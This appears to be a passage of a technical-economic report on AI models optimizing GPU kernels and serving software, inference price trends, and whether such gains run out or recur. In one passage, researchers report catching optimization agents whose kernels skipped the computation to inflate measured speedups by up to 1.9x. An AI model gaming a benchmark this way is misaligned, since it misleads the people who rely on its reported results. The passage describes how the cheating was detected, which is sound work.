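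| Google, scheduling | 0.7% of resources recovered | 1.007x | Google's data centres | Previous production rule |
| Meta, Andromeda | Over 60% more throughput | Over 1.6x | Inference for one ads model | Highly optimized kernels |
| Meta, MTIA | Over 25% more throughput | Over 1.25x | Training of one ads model | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 load balancing | Over 20% faster | Over 1.2x | Token generation | Fixed number of chunks |
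| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 kernels and forward pass | 20% lower cost | 1.25x | End-to-end serving cost | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 draft model | Over 15% more efficient | Over 1.15x | Token generation | Earlier draft model |

The multipliers in the table aren't comparable, because the 1.6x applies to one model and the 1.007x to a worldwide fleet. Some of the wording is also ambiguous. If Google's 23% speedup meant 23% less running time, the multiplier would be 1.30x and the kernel's inferred time share would be slightly over 4%.

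Only one row, the 1.01x, measures faster training of a frontier language model. It is also the most literal example of the feedback loop, since Gemini models helped speed up Gemini's own training. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that the feedback loop takes months to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. The large multipliers come from serving and ads. Those speedups free up chips, but the developer then has to decide whether to use them for research.

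### Why OpenAI's three gains may not multiply

OpenAI's accounts don't give enough information to combine its three reported gains. Multiplying them (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.15) gives about 1.7x, which would mean that models cut the cost of serving a token by about 42% within a few months. The accounts don't establish any of the conditions this calculation requires, which are that the gains are independent, that all three measure the same quantity, and that each baseline includes the gains before it.

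The three gains seem to measure different quantities. The 20% is a reduction in total serving cost, while the other two apply only to token generation, and serving also includes reading each prompt. Suppose generation and prompt reading each made up half of the original serving cost. Load balancing and the draft model would reduce the generation half from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (1.2 × 1.15) = 0.36, leaving a total of 0.86. Reducing that total by 20% leaves 0.69, an overall gain of about 1.45x. The gain would be smaller for workloads with long prompts and short answers, which are common with coding agents.

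Another problem is that the figures have different baselines. The April figure describes the system that served GPT-5.5, and the July figures describe work on GPT-5.6, a family of new models. Rules for dividing requests that suited the old model may help the new ones less. OpenAI also kept working on load balancing, so it may have had to recover part of the April gain for GPT-5.6. Speculative decoding relies on spare arithmetic capacity, which better kernels and load balancing may already have put to use.

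The gain could also exceed 1.7x, since two of the three figures are minimums and OpenAI gave no number for its later work on load balancing. But the only figure it has published for the full cost of serving is the 20% reduction, so its accounts directly support only a 1.25x gain. The saving may not lower prices, since OpenAI can keep it or pass it on.

### How much credit the models deserve

Almost everything in the table is a developer's account of its own system. Outsiders can't time Gemini's training or audit OpenAI's costs. Meta's KernelEvolve paper is a partial exception because ISCA, a computer architecture conference, accepted it. However, conference reviewers don't normally rerun a company's production models.

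Two of the companies sell the systems they describe: Google sells AlphaEvolve and OpenAI sells Codex. Google Cloud has offered AlphaEvolve to all its customers since July 2026 and cites Google's internal gains in the announcement. A company has good reason to measure its own computing costs accurately, but it also chooses which measurements to publish.

Soon after Google announced AlphaEvolve, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025). He found the infrastructure gains impressive but wrote that Google had given too little information to evaluate them, and that he was not an expert in those areas. He asked Google to publish the human time, number of attempts and computing resources behind AlphaEvolve's results, including the failures. Google gave rough success rates for mathematics, where AlphaEvolve improved on the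 best known answer in about 20% of more than 50 problems and matched it in about 75%, but published no such rates for kernels or data centres.

If Google tried AlphaEvolve on 50 kernels and reported only the one search that worked, Gemini's training still became 1% shorter. The 49 unreported failures would add to the compute used and would be a reason not to expect 1% from the next search. Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating each candidate. A thousand candidates at that rate would use 100,000 hours, more than twice the 44,000 chip-hours that a 1% gain saves on the example run. Timing a kernel should take far less than 100 hours, so the actual search probably used little compute, but the white paper gives no total.

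#### The human share

People did a good deal of the work in each of these cases. In the tiling project, Google's engineers limited the search to choosing tile sizes, so they didn't have to worry about wrong answers. They also built the evaluation and gathered the input shapes. The white paper's acknowledgements list one person who led the Gemini kernel project, another who made significant contributions to it, several who advised or reviewed, and six who helped with the changes to the compiler's output. At OpenAI, staff trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels and invested in tools to check them.

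The time such preparation takes is rarely public. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out how to specify their problems so that the system would produce valid solutions. Kernels should be easier to specify because speed and correctness are simple to define, but someone still has to choose the target and accept the result. JetBrains used AlphaEvolve to speed up its programming tools, and engineering director Dmitrii Batkovich says engineers there still "own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

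The developers' claims about the model's role have become stronger. In April, OpenAI wrote that Codex helped its team go "faster from idea to benchmarkable implementation". In July, it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote production kernels autonomously. The models improved between April and July, but "autonomously" leaves unclear how many engineers selected the kernels, rejected bad versions or handled the rollout.

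#### The missing counterfactual

Before-and-after figures compare new code with old code, so they don't show how much of the gain to credit to the model. That would require a comparison with what engineers would have achieved without it, which none of the three companies has published. Meta comes closest, claiming that KernelEvolve's kernels often match or exceed those of human experts, but its April account doesn't give the number or results of head-to-head comparisons.

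Sometimes the model adds nothing to the final result. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit, and TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the chip-design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would have gained just as much without AlphaEvolve. If Google had reported only the saving, it would have looked like the model's achievement.

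In other cases nearly all of the gain may be due to the model. For example, Meta would never have assigned an expert to most of its rarely used operators, because an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each kernel for each type of chip. The Gemini kernel is somewhere in between, because Google's engineers already had a heuristic and could probably have found a better one with enough months, or used software to time the tile sizes for the most common shapes.

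For kernels like that, the model's main contribution is to produce the speedup sooner. Suppose engineers would have reached the same speed three months later, and the kernel stays in use for 18 months before a new chip replaces it. The model is then responsible for three months of the saving, or a sixth of the total, plus whatever the engineers did with the time they got back. If they used it to speed up a larger kernel, that might save more than the first speedup did, but a developer would normally report it as the engineers' work.

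## How much serving and kernel engineering has cut inference costs

OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs is small compared with the general decline in inference prices. Estimates of that decline at a fixed level of capability range from less than 2x to 50x or more per year. They differ mainly because they measure different things, and serving software accounts for only part of the decline in each.

### Token prices, serving costs and task prices

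People use "inference cost" for three quantities:

- the price of a token, which is what a provider charges, usually per million tokens
- the cost of a token, which is what the provider spends to produce it
- the price of a finished task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses

Faster kernels lower the cost of inference, but the price falls only if the provider passes on the saving. The price of a task also depends on how much text the model generates to complete it.

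In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published one day's figures for serving its V3 and R1 models, which show a large gap between price and cost. Its servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the chips cost $87,072. At R1's list prices, the same tokens would have brought in $562,027, about 6.5 times as much. DeepSeek's actual revenue was well below that, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the chat app was free and the company gave discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out training and staff. But even if the whole chip cost is assigned to the output tokens, they cost about $0.52 per million, against a list price of $2.19. With that much margin, a provider can cut its price severalfold without improving its software, and it doesn't have to cut the price when the software improves.

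The price of a task depends on the mix of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives the mix for coding agents running at low effort, using the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

These shares, from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), imply that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one and that an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one. If the provider charged the fresh price for all input, the same runs would cost 3.4 times as much, or 4.4 times as much at the highest effort setting. The discount exists because the server keeps the KV cache between turns, so serving software has already made this kind of work several times cheaper. A price index that tracks only fresh input and output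 does not include this saving.

Models can also make tasks cheaper by writing less. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol reached a new high on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. At equal token prices, its output would cost less than half as much, without any change to a kernel.

### How fast prices have fallen

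Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching a benchmark score fell, using six benchmarks and about three years of data. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40x a year. For other milestones, the yearly decline ranged from 9x to 900x, with a median of about 50x. In the underlying data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, beat its score for $0.12 per million in December 2024. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch was unsure whether they would persist.

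Those are prices per token, and newer models often write many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech accounted for this by multiplying each model's prices by the tokens it used to complete a benchmark. They found that the price of a given score fell about 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They also covered a later period and many more models than Epoch had. The result is more certain for science and mathematics questions than for software engineering, where 13 data points gave a range from a price increase to a 32x fall.

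Epoch AI's newer estimate, published in a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also covers whole tasks. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13x a year, based on the cheapest model that could reach each score and the tokens it used. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the report, one of OpenAI's o3-series models reached a certain GPQA Diamond score for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004.

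The lowest estimates come from indices that follow the whole market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model and estimated that the price at constant capability fell about 40% (1.7x) a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other treatments of measurement error and a smaller set of benchmarks gave 1.4x to 2.4x a year. The price did not clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026. In the revised paper, Zhu withdrew an earlier finding that the price per finished task had declined, because every interval included zero. For the per-task estimates, Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to all the earlier months.

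| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token price | Cheapest token at a fixed score | Median about 50x |
| Epoch AI, task price | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | 5x to 10x |
| Zhu | Listed token prices, adjusted for capability | 1.4x to 2.4x |

The average price of models on sale should fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest suitable one, since few users switch every month. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a capability threshold, the price fell 1.6x or 2.3x a year, depending on the threshold. That is still far below 13x, and the gap is hard to explain precisely because of the different periods and the uncounted tokens.

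Much of the remaining disagreement between estimates arises because prices fall faster for capabilities that models reached recently, so studies that focus on recent milestones report much faster declines. In Epoch's task data, the price falls 66% a quarter when a score is new and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75x and 4.7x if sustained for a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, with prices falling 31x a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7x in the lowest.

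These savings do not necessarily lower AI bills. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on a benchmark has become 3x to 18x more expensive each year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. It puts that cost at roughly 3% of what a human would cost for tasks that a model completes half the time.

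### What made prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall into three parts. Hardware becomes about 1.43x cheaper each year for the same performance. They estimate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which any host can run and which should therefore sell near cost. Whatever remains, about 3x a year, they call algorithmic progress. Their published rates for all models and for open models allow a rough version of the calculation:

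| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Competition | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| Everything else | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

"Everything else" includes serving software as well as better training, smaller models and lower precision. The paper defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations a task needs, but prices also fall when a kernel does the same operations faster, so the 3x covers both effects. Its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is roughly 1.5x to 7x. To support the estimate, Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment that found a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, which is only about 1.8x a year.

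#### Smaller models

The largest part of the remainder probably comes from small models catching up with older, bigger ones. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, Llama 3.2 3B scored higher than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test and cost $0.08, a 750-fold fall. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and the Llama model has 3 billion, so if the cost of a token is proportional to the number of weights, size accounts for about 58x of the fall and everything else for 13x. Hardware improving at 1.43x a year would account for 2.8x of that 13x, leaving about 4.7x over nearly three years for serving software, lower precision and thinner margins. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-3, from $60 to $20 in September 2022, could explain most of that 4.7x.

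#### Newer chips

The hardware figure is consistent with the longer-term trend. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar has risen about 37 times, or roughly 1.5x a year. Generation depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, so the gain for a particular serving system may be quite different.

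#### Lower precision

Storing weights and caches in fewer bits reduces the bytes a chip must move for each token. In the earlier LLaMA 2-13B example, loading the weights takes about 4 of the 12 milliseconds in an eight-request step. Halving the precision of the weights would cut the step to 10 milliseconds, a 1.2x speedup. Halving the precision of the cache too would make the speedup 2x, provided the model's answers stayed as good. The venture capital firm a16z was less sure, in its November 2024 post on falling inference prices, that this source of savings would keep growing.

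#### Margins

A developer with the only model at a certain level can charge extra until rivals catch up. Emberson and Roodman suggest this may be why new capabilities lose value so quickly, though they did not test it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that prices can fall like this without any change in the cost of production.

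#### What is left for serving software

Serving software speeds up old models as well as new ones. If it cut costs by 3x a year and hosts passed the saving on, prices should fall at least 3x a year at every level of capability. In the lowest band that Gundlach and colleagues studied, they fell only 1.7x, or 1.2x after dividing by the hardware gain. This is a loose bound, because few models fall in each band and some techniques help large models more than small ones. But it suggests that the 31x fall at the top came mostly from better small models and shrinking margins.

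### What the main serving techniques save

People designed the most important serving techniques, mostly between 2022 and 2024, before AI models could do much of this work. Each technique lowers the cost per token by increasing the number of tokens a chip produces per hour.

Continuous batching keeps the batch full by replacing each request as it finishes. Suppose eight requests start together and the longest answer has 800 tokens while the average has 200. A server that waits for the longest answer uses only a quarter of its capacity, so continuous batching could raise throughput by up to 4x. Orca, a 2022 paper, reported a much larger gain. On a model the size of GPT-3, its system handled 36.9 times as many requests as Nvidia's FasterTransformer at the same response time. Part of that gain came from a weak baseline, because FasterTransformer could meet the response time only with small batches.

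Paged cache memory allows larger batches. In 2023, vLLM's developers found that earlier serving systems filled only 20% to 38% of their reserved cache memory with actual tokens. vLLM introduced PagedAttention, which stores the cache in small blocks so that more requests fit in memory, and achieved 2 to 4 times the throughput of systems including Orca.

Fast attention kernels reduce the traffic between the processor and its large memory. FlashAttention-2, which Tri Dao published in 2023, ran about twice as fast as the original FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve later sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32%, starting from code that already had these improvements. Both speedups reduce serving costs by a smaller proportion, because attention is only part of the running time.

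Google researchers reported that their version of speculative decoding made an 11-billion-weight model 2x to 3x faster with identical outputs. Output is 53.6% of spending for the coding agents described above, so if prices track costs, producing it twice as fast would cut the whole bill by a factor of 1.37. OpenAI's gain of more than 15% from a new draft model is smaller partly because OpenAI already used speculative decoding.

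Processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips stops the two phases from interfering. On shared chips, a long new prompt can delay the next token for every waiting user. Separation also lets the operator choose the batch size and number of chips for each phase. DistServe, a research system from 2024, served up to 7.4 times as many requests as other systems while meeting its limits on response time. The gain is largest when those limits are strict, because the operator of a shared system must then leave a lot of capacity idle. DeepSeek also separates the two phases.

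Multiplying these figures would give costs hundreds of times lower, which no provider has achieved. The figures come from different models, and several baselines are systems nobody would choose today. A host that adopted these techniques in 2023 can't get the same saving again in 2025, so much of their benefit predates the period Gundlach and colleagues measured.

### The same model on the same chip

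The cleanest way to measure software's contribution is to run the same model on the same type of chip before and after an update. In March 2024, Nvidia reported that the H100's speed on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had nearly tripled in six months in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The gain came mainly from TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's new serving library. This result is strong evidence that software alone can make a large difference, although the H100 was fairly new and its software still immature. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX allows similar comparisons for newer models because it repeats its measurements as serving software changes. Results on such benchmarks are the best a vendor can achieve on a standard workload, and a provider with real traffic may gain less.

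Prices for identical models are weaker evidence, because they include margins. In Epoch's data, the listed price per million tokens fell from $0.20 to $0.13 for Llama 2 7B (about 1.5x) and from $0.35 to $0.22 for Llama 2 13B (about 1.6x) in little more than four months, between December 2023 and April 2024. Since the models had not changed, the drops must have come from cheaper chips, better software, lower precision or thinner margins.

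Zhu followed each model's listing from month to month and found that prices for models already on sale fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the overall decline came from new, more capable models at similar prices. Yet OpenAI alone reported a 20% cut in serving costs in that period. Providers seem to keep most software savings or use them to offer a better model at the old price. Unpublished discounts may hide some of the price change.

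### How much of the fall model-written software could explain

OpenAI's three published gains multiply to about 1.7x if they are independent. The table compares this with the yearly fall in prices on a logarithmic scale, and does the same for 1.25x, the cut in the full cost of serving that OpenAI reported directly:

| Yearly fall in price | Share explained by 1.7x | Share explained by 1.25x |
|---|---|---|
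| 5x | 33% | 14% |
| 10x | 23% | 10% |
| 13x | 21% | 9% |
| 50x | 14% | 6% |

Model-written software could account for between a quarter and a third of the fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured, or about a seventh of Epoch's median. It can't account for all of Zhu's 1.7x fall, although the estimate is large enough to, because Zhu attributes that fall to new models rather than to cheaper serving of existing ones.

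The shares in the middle column are upper-end illustrations, mainly because they are based on the assumption that the three gains multiply. If generating tokens makes up half of serving costs, as in the earlier example, the combined gain is about 1.45x, which is 23% of a 5x fall in costs or 16% of a 10x fall.

They also credit the models alone for work that engineers shared in, and assume that one company's costs set the market price. The cheapest model at a given level often comes from another developer, whose software may have been built without any automated optimization.

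However, OpenAI reported these gains within about three months, so a full year might bring more. The 1.7x is a generous reading of what OpenAI has published, but it is not a limit on what models could save.

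## Whether the gains run out or recur

Faster code can recover only the chip time that existing code wastes, and the hardware's limits determine how much that is. This is a reason to expect the gains from automated kernel optimization to run out. But new chips and model designs create new waste, so the gains might recur.

### The two arguments

The saturation argument goes like this:

1. Any given computation has a minimum running time on a given chip, its hardware bound.
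2. The code that uses most of developers' chip time already runs close to that bound.
3. Once a kernel has reached its bound, nobody can speed it up again.
4. Developers keep running much the same computations on much the same chips.

The remaining gains are therefore small, and each one comes only once.

The recurrence argument goes like this:

1. New chips, architectures, number formats and input shapes keep arriving, and existing code runs well below the bound on them.
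2. Models close these gaps sooner than engineers would, and cheaply enough to cover kernels that no expert had time for.
3. The kernels with gaps take up a substantial share of developers' chip time.

The gains therefore return with each new chip or model design.

Both sides can agree that a kernel's performance has an upper bound. They disagree about how close the important code is to that bound and how often changes such as new chips move it further away. Even if the gains recur, effective compute need not grow any faster than before, because the gain that comes with each new chip may only make up for a loss that the same chip caused.

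### The most that faster code can add

The largest speedup still available to a system is 1 ÷ u, where u is its hardware bound (the shortest running time the hardware allows) divided by its actual running time. A system at u = 40% can gain at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5x, however good the model that optimizes it. It could repeat OpenAI's 1.25x serving gain four times, for a total of 2.44x, and would then have almost nothing left to gain.

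Llama 4 reportedly trained at 39% of its chips' peak speed, which would leave room for a 2.6x speedup if code could reach that peak. An H100 can usually reach around 80–85% of its peak, so the limit is closer to 2.1x, and lower if communication between chips causes part of the shortfall.

For a system made of several kernels, the maximum speedup is 1 divided by the sum of each kernel's time share multiplied by its u. Suppose tuned kernels take 60% of the time and run at 80% of their bound, while neglected ones take 40% and run at 25%. If every kernel ran at its bound, the system would need 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58 of the old time, a 1.7x speedup. Bringing only the neglected kernels to their bound would give 1.4x.

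#### Why peak arithmetic is the wrong bound for token generation

Suppose a model with 13 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, answers one request on an H100. To produce each token, the chip has to read 26 billion bytes of weights, which takes 7.8 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic, about 26 billion operations, takes 0.026 milliseconds at peak speed. Even a perfect kernel would therefore reach only about 0.3% of peak arithmetic speed, so comparing it with the peak would wrongly suggest that it could run 300 times as fast.

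If the chip serves 32 requests together, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the figure rises to about 11%, not counting the time to read the requests' caches. Larger batches, lower precision and speculative decoding all reduce the minimum time per token, whereas a better kernel can only bring the actual time closer to that minimum.

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in profiler readings, where the arithmetic units of a memory-bound softmax kernel always look underused.

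### How close existing code comes

SOLAR automatically calculates the hardware bound, which Nvidia's engineers call the "speed of light", from a program's source code. A language model translates the program into simple loops, and software runs the translation to check that it gives the same output as the original. Ordinary code then calculates the bound from the loops. Huang and colleagues used the model only for translation because it was unreliable at estimating bounds. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the bound directly, it was right for 96% of KernelBench's single operations but only 38% of its complete network designs.

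They then compared the bounds with PyTorch's actual running times on an H100. These are the average speedups that the bounds would allow:

| KernelBench problems | Over ordinary PyTorch | Over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.3x | 3.7x |
| Short sequences of operations | 21.6x | 14.3x |
| Complete network designs | 54.6x | 47.7x |
| Full published models, a newer fourth level | 10.2x | 4.8x |

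Much of this room for speedup may not exist. The calculation assumes that the chip's small, fast memory can hold all the data a kernel needs, so each number has to cross from the large memory only once. With a more realistic memory size, kernels have to load some data repeatedly, which cuts the possible speedup from 4.3x to 1.9x on single operations and from 21.6x to 10.5x on short sequences. By this measure, PyTorch's kernels for single operations already run at about half of their bound.

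A bound can also be too strict. SOLAR calculates its bound from the shapes of the inputs and ignores their values, so it misses shortcuts such as skipping the zeros in a diagonal matrix. A kernel that uses such a shortcut can legitimately beat the bound.

#### SOL-ExecBench

PyTorch's ordinary code is a weak stand-in for what developers run in production. Edward Lin, Sahil Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a harder test with 235 problems taken from 124 recent AI models, for Nvidia's B200 GPU. The test scores each kernel by how much of the gap between a baseline and the hardware bound it closes. If B is the baseline's running time, H the hardware bound and K the new kernel's running time:

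score = (B − H) ÷ ((K − H) + (B − H))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With a baseline of 100 milliseconds and a bound of 50, a kernel that takes 75 milliseconds scores 50 ÷ (25 + 50) = 0.67. The fraction of the gap between baseline and bound that remains is 1 ÷ score − 1, or 0.5 here.

Nvidia first had AI agents improve the original PyTorch code, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The agents' median score was 0.732, so they closed roughly 63% of the gap on a typical problem. Speedup was a poor guide to how much room for improvement remained. Some kernels ran 10 times as fast as the original code but still took more than 10 times as long as their bound allowed. The benchmark's designers now use the agents' solutions as the baseline, which makes a given score harder to reach.

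#### The Cursor and Nvidia run

In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Wilson Lin, Sahil Modi and colleagues describe a longer attempt by Nvidia and Cursor, an AI programming tools company, at the same 235 problems. One agent planned the work and divided it among others, which wrote, tested and timed kernels on 27 B200 GPUs for three weeks without help from developers. The baseline was PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimized.

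The system beat this baseline on 149 problems and was more than twice as fast on 45 of them. Its geometric mean speedup was 1.38x. The median score was only 0.56, which leaves about 79% of the gap open. Wilson Lin and colleagues believe that more GPUs would improve the results considerably. Some of the bounds may instead be too low for any kernel to reach, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

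The run's results on well-known kernels are more informative. For matrix multiplication, the system's kernel ran at 86% of the speed of Nvidia's cuBLAS library, although it was up to 9% faster on some of the shapes used in token generation. For an attention kernel used to process prompts, the system's version outperformed the expert-optimized library FlashInfer by 84% and scored 0.9722. If the score and the speedup use the same baseline, the new kernel takes about 3% longer than its hardware bound.

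These results give mixed support to the claim that heavily used code already runs close to its bound. The claim seems right for matrix multiplication, where three weeks of automated work didn't match the library overall. But experts had left room for an almost twofold speedup in an attention kernel that serving systems use.

#### A record by an automated research system

Recursive, a startup trying to build AI that improves itself, has set a new record on SOL-ExecBench with an automated research system, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with AWS*. The mean score reportedly rose from 0.699 to 0.754. For a kernel with those scores, the remaining gap would shrink from 43% of the baseline's gap to 33%.

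The speedup from this improvement depends on how slow the baseline was. If the baseline took twice as long as the hardware bound, the kernel became 1.08x as fast, and if it took five times as long, 1.18x. The largest speedup still possible would then be 1.33x in the first case and 2.3x in the second. Scores like these are comparable only if they use the same baseline, and Nvidia may replace the benchmark's baselines as better kernels appear. Amazon is a business partner of Recursive, so it is not an independent source for the record.

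### Diminishing returns on a single kernel

If each kernel has a fixed bound, an automated search should stop when it gets close. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call speed-of-light guidance, in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. Their system calculates the bound before writing any code and gives it to the model, which uses it to choose which optimizations to try. A scheduler also stops work on a kernel that is close to its bound or has stopped improving, and moves the effort to kernels with more room to improve.

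On 59 KernelBench problems relevant to language models, GPT-5-mini's kernels averaged 0.40x the speed of PyTorch's when it wrote ordinary low-level code. When Hari and colleagues had it write in a compact language with fewer choices, the average rose to 1.27x. Telling it how much room for improvement remained raised the average to 1.56x, and GPT-5 with the same help reached 2.07x.

The scheduler saved between 19% and 43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the speedup. Much of each search therefore added very little speedup. This fits the saturation argument for a single kernel, although some searches may have stalled because the model stopped finding improvements before the kernel reached its bound.

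Hari and colleagues also used the bound to help catch kernels that skipped the computation. Without checks for such cheating, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a similar system that steers its search with measurements from Nvidia's profiler, including how well the program uses memory and arithmetic.

### What reopens the gap

Nvidia adds important features to its GPUs every year or two, and Hari and colleagues expect that many developers without AI help won't finish optimizing for one generation before the next arrives. All of them work for Nvidia, which sells the new chips. But software improvements nearly tripled the H100's speed on GPT-J in six months, which suggests that the early software ran at no more than about a third of the chip's limit.

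A new chip can also change which optimizations are useful. Huang and colleagues calculated bounds for one block of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on several Nvidia chips. Fusing the block's operations lowered the bound by 1.8x on a B200 and by 14.5x on Jetson Thor, a chip for robots. The B200 moves 8 trillion bytes a second, while Jetson Thor moves only 0.27 trillion. An engineer could therefore leave some operations unfused on the B200 with little loss of performance, but would lose far more by doing so on Jetson Thor.

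Longer inputs have a similar effect. On Jetson Thor, the same block is memory-bound with 512 tokens of text and compute-bound from about 4,000, so a kernel tuned for short prompts may have a different bottleneck on long ones.

Number formats also create new gaps. Huang and colleagues compared the best running times achieved on 3,957 workloads with their bounds. Kernels for low-precision arithmetic had the largest average gap, at 35.8x, compared with about 10x to 11x for single operations and short sequences. These gaps look too large to close fully, but low-precision formats are newer, so engineers may have spent less time on them.

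In *KLINEAGE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the resources needed to teach a model about a new chip. Their system has a model remove optimizations one at a time from expert-written kernels, checking after each step that the simpler kernel still works. Reversing these steps gives a record of when each optimization applies, which the system uses to write other kernels.

Zhang and colleagues had to build a separate record for each chip, which cost $131 for the H100 and $92 for the RTX PRO 6000. For another $10 per kernel, the system then wrote kernels that averaged 1.12x the speed of the vendors' reference versions. This was an easy test, because the system had learned from the same five kernels. On five new operations on the H100, its kernels were 1.73x as fast as those of an agent given only the experts' source code.

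The evidence that gaps recur is therefore strong, and closing one may cost a few hundred dollars if experts have already written good code for the chip. A new chip would at first have no expert kernels for such a system to learn from.

### How much chip time the neglected kernels take

Closing a large performance gap in a rarely used kernel adds little to effective compute. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, tested VibeServe, a system in which models write a whole serving stack for one particular deployment. On an already heavily optimized mainstream setup, VibeServe only matched vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving systems. On unusual deployments it was 1.69x to 6.27x as fast. Each argument is therefore right about part of the market, and the total gain depends on how much computing runs on each kind of deployment.

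Cursor and Nvidia measured this dilution. Their new attention kernel was 84% faster, but putting it into SGLang cut the time to produce the first token of an answer by only about 3%. This attention step takes 2–5% of the time spent reading a prompt, so by Amdahl's law an 84% speedup should make the whole phase at most 1.023x as fast. The measured gain is slightly larger, which may be noise or may mean the step took a larger share of the time in their test. Either way, the kernel is now so close to its bound that further work on it would add almost nothing.

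Agarwal and colleagues' profiles suggest that the neglected kernels take 9–17% of the running time when serving a large language model, but most of it for a recommender. The case for recurring gains is therefore good for a company like Meta, which has thousands of unusual kernels, but weaker for a developer that serves one language model to everyone, unless the model's architecture changes often.

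### A higher level or faster growth

Even if the gaps return with every chip, closing them sooner might only raise effective compute once, without making it grow faster. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every 24 months and is twice as fast as the last. Software starts at 40% of each new chip's bound and reaches 80% after steady work. If engineers need 12 months to get there, the software averages 60% in the first year and 80% in the second, or 70% over the chip's life. If models do the same work in one month, the average over the chip's life is 79%.

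The developer gets 1.13x as much computing from each chip in every generation, so the gain doesn't accumulate. Effective compute still doubles with each generation. Even instant optimization would raise the average only to 80%, a gain of 1.14x, because faster optimization shortens the time a chip spends below its bound but doesn't raise the bound.

The one-time gain is larger if chips arrive faster:

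| | Chip lasts 24 months | Chip lasts 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 12 months to tune | 70% of the bound | 60% |
| Models, 1 month to tune | 79% | 78% |
| Gain from automation | 1.13x | 1.31x |

A developer's reports could easily hide the difference between a one-time gain and lasting growth. In this example, the developer could truthfully report a 2x software gain on every new chip. But at launch, the new chip at 40% is no faster than the old one at 80%, so the chip and software together give 2x per generation, not 4x.

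The utilization of large training runs has shown no clear upward trend, which roughly fits this pattern. The gap between actual and peak hardware speed kept reopening, as expected if the gains recur, but software did little to raise utilization lastingly.

Growth can look faster in the year a developer adopts automation, because the 1.13x gain adds to the usual improvement in hardware. It can also look faster while models work through the backlog of kernels that experts never optimized. After that, only newly written kernels can add more. Models have been improving production kernels only since about 2025, which is too short a time to tell a one-time gain from a faster trend.

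### Moving the bound

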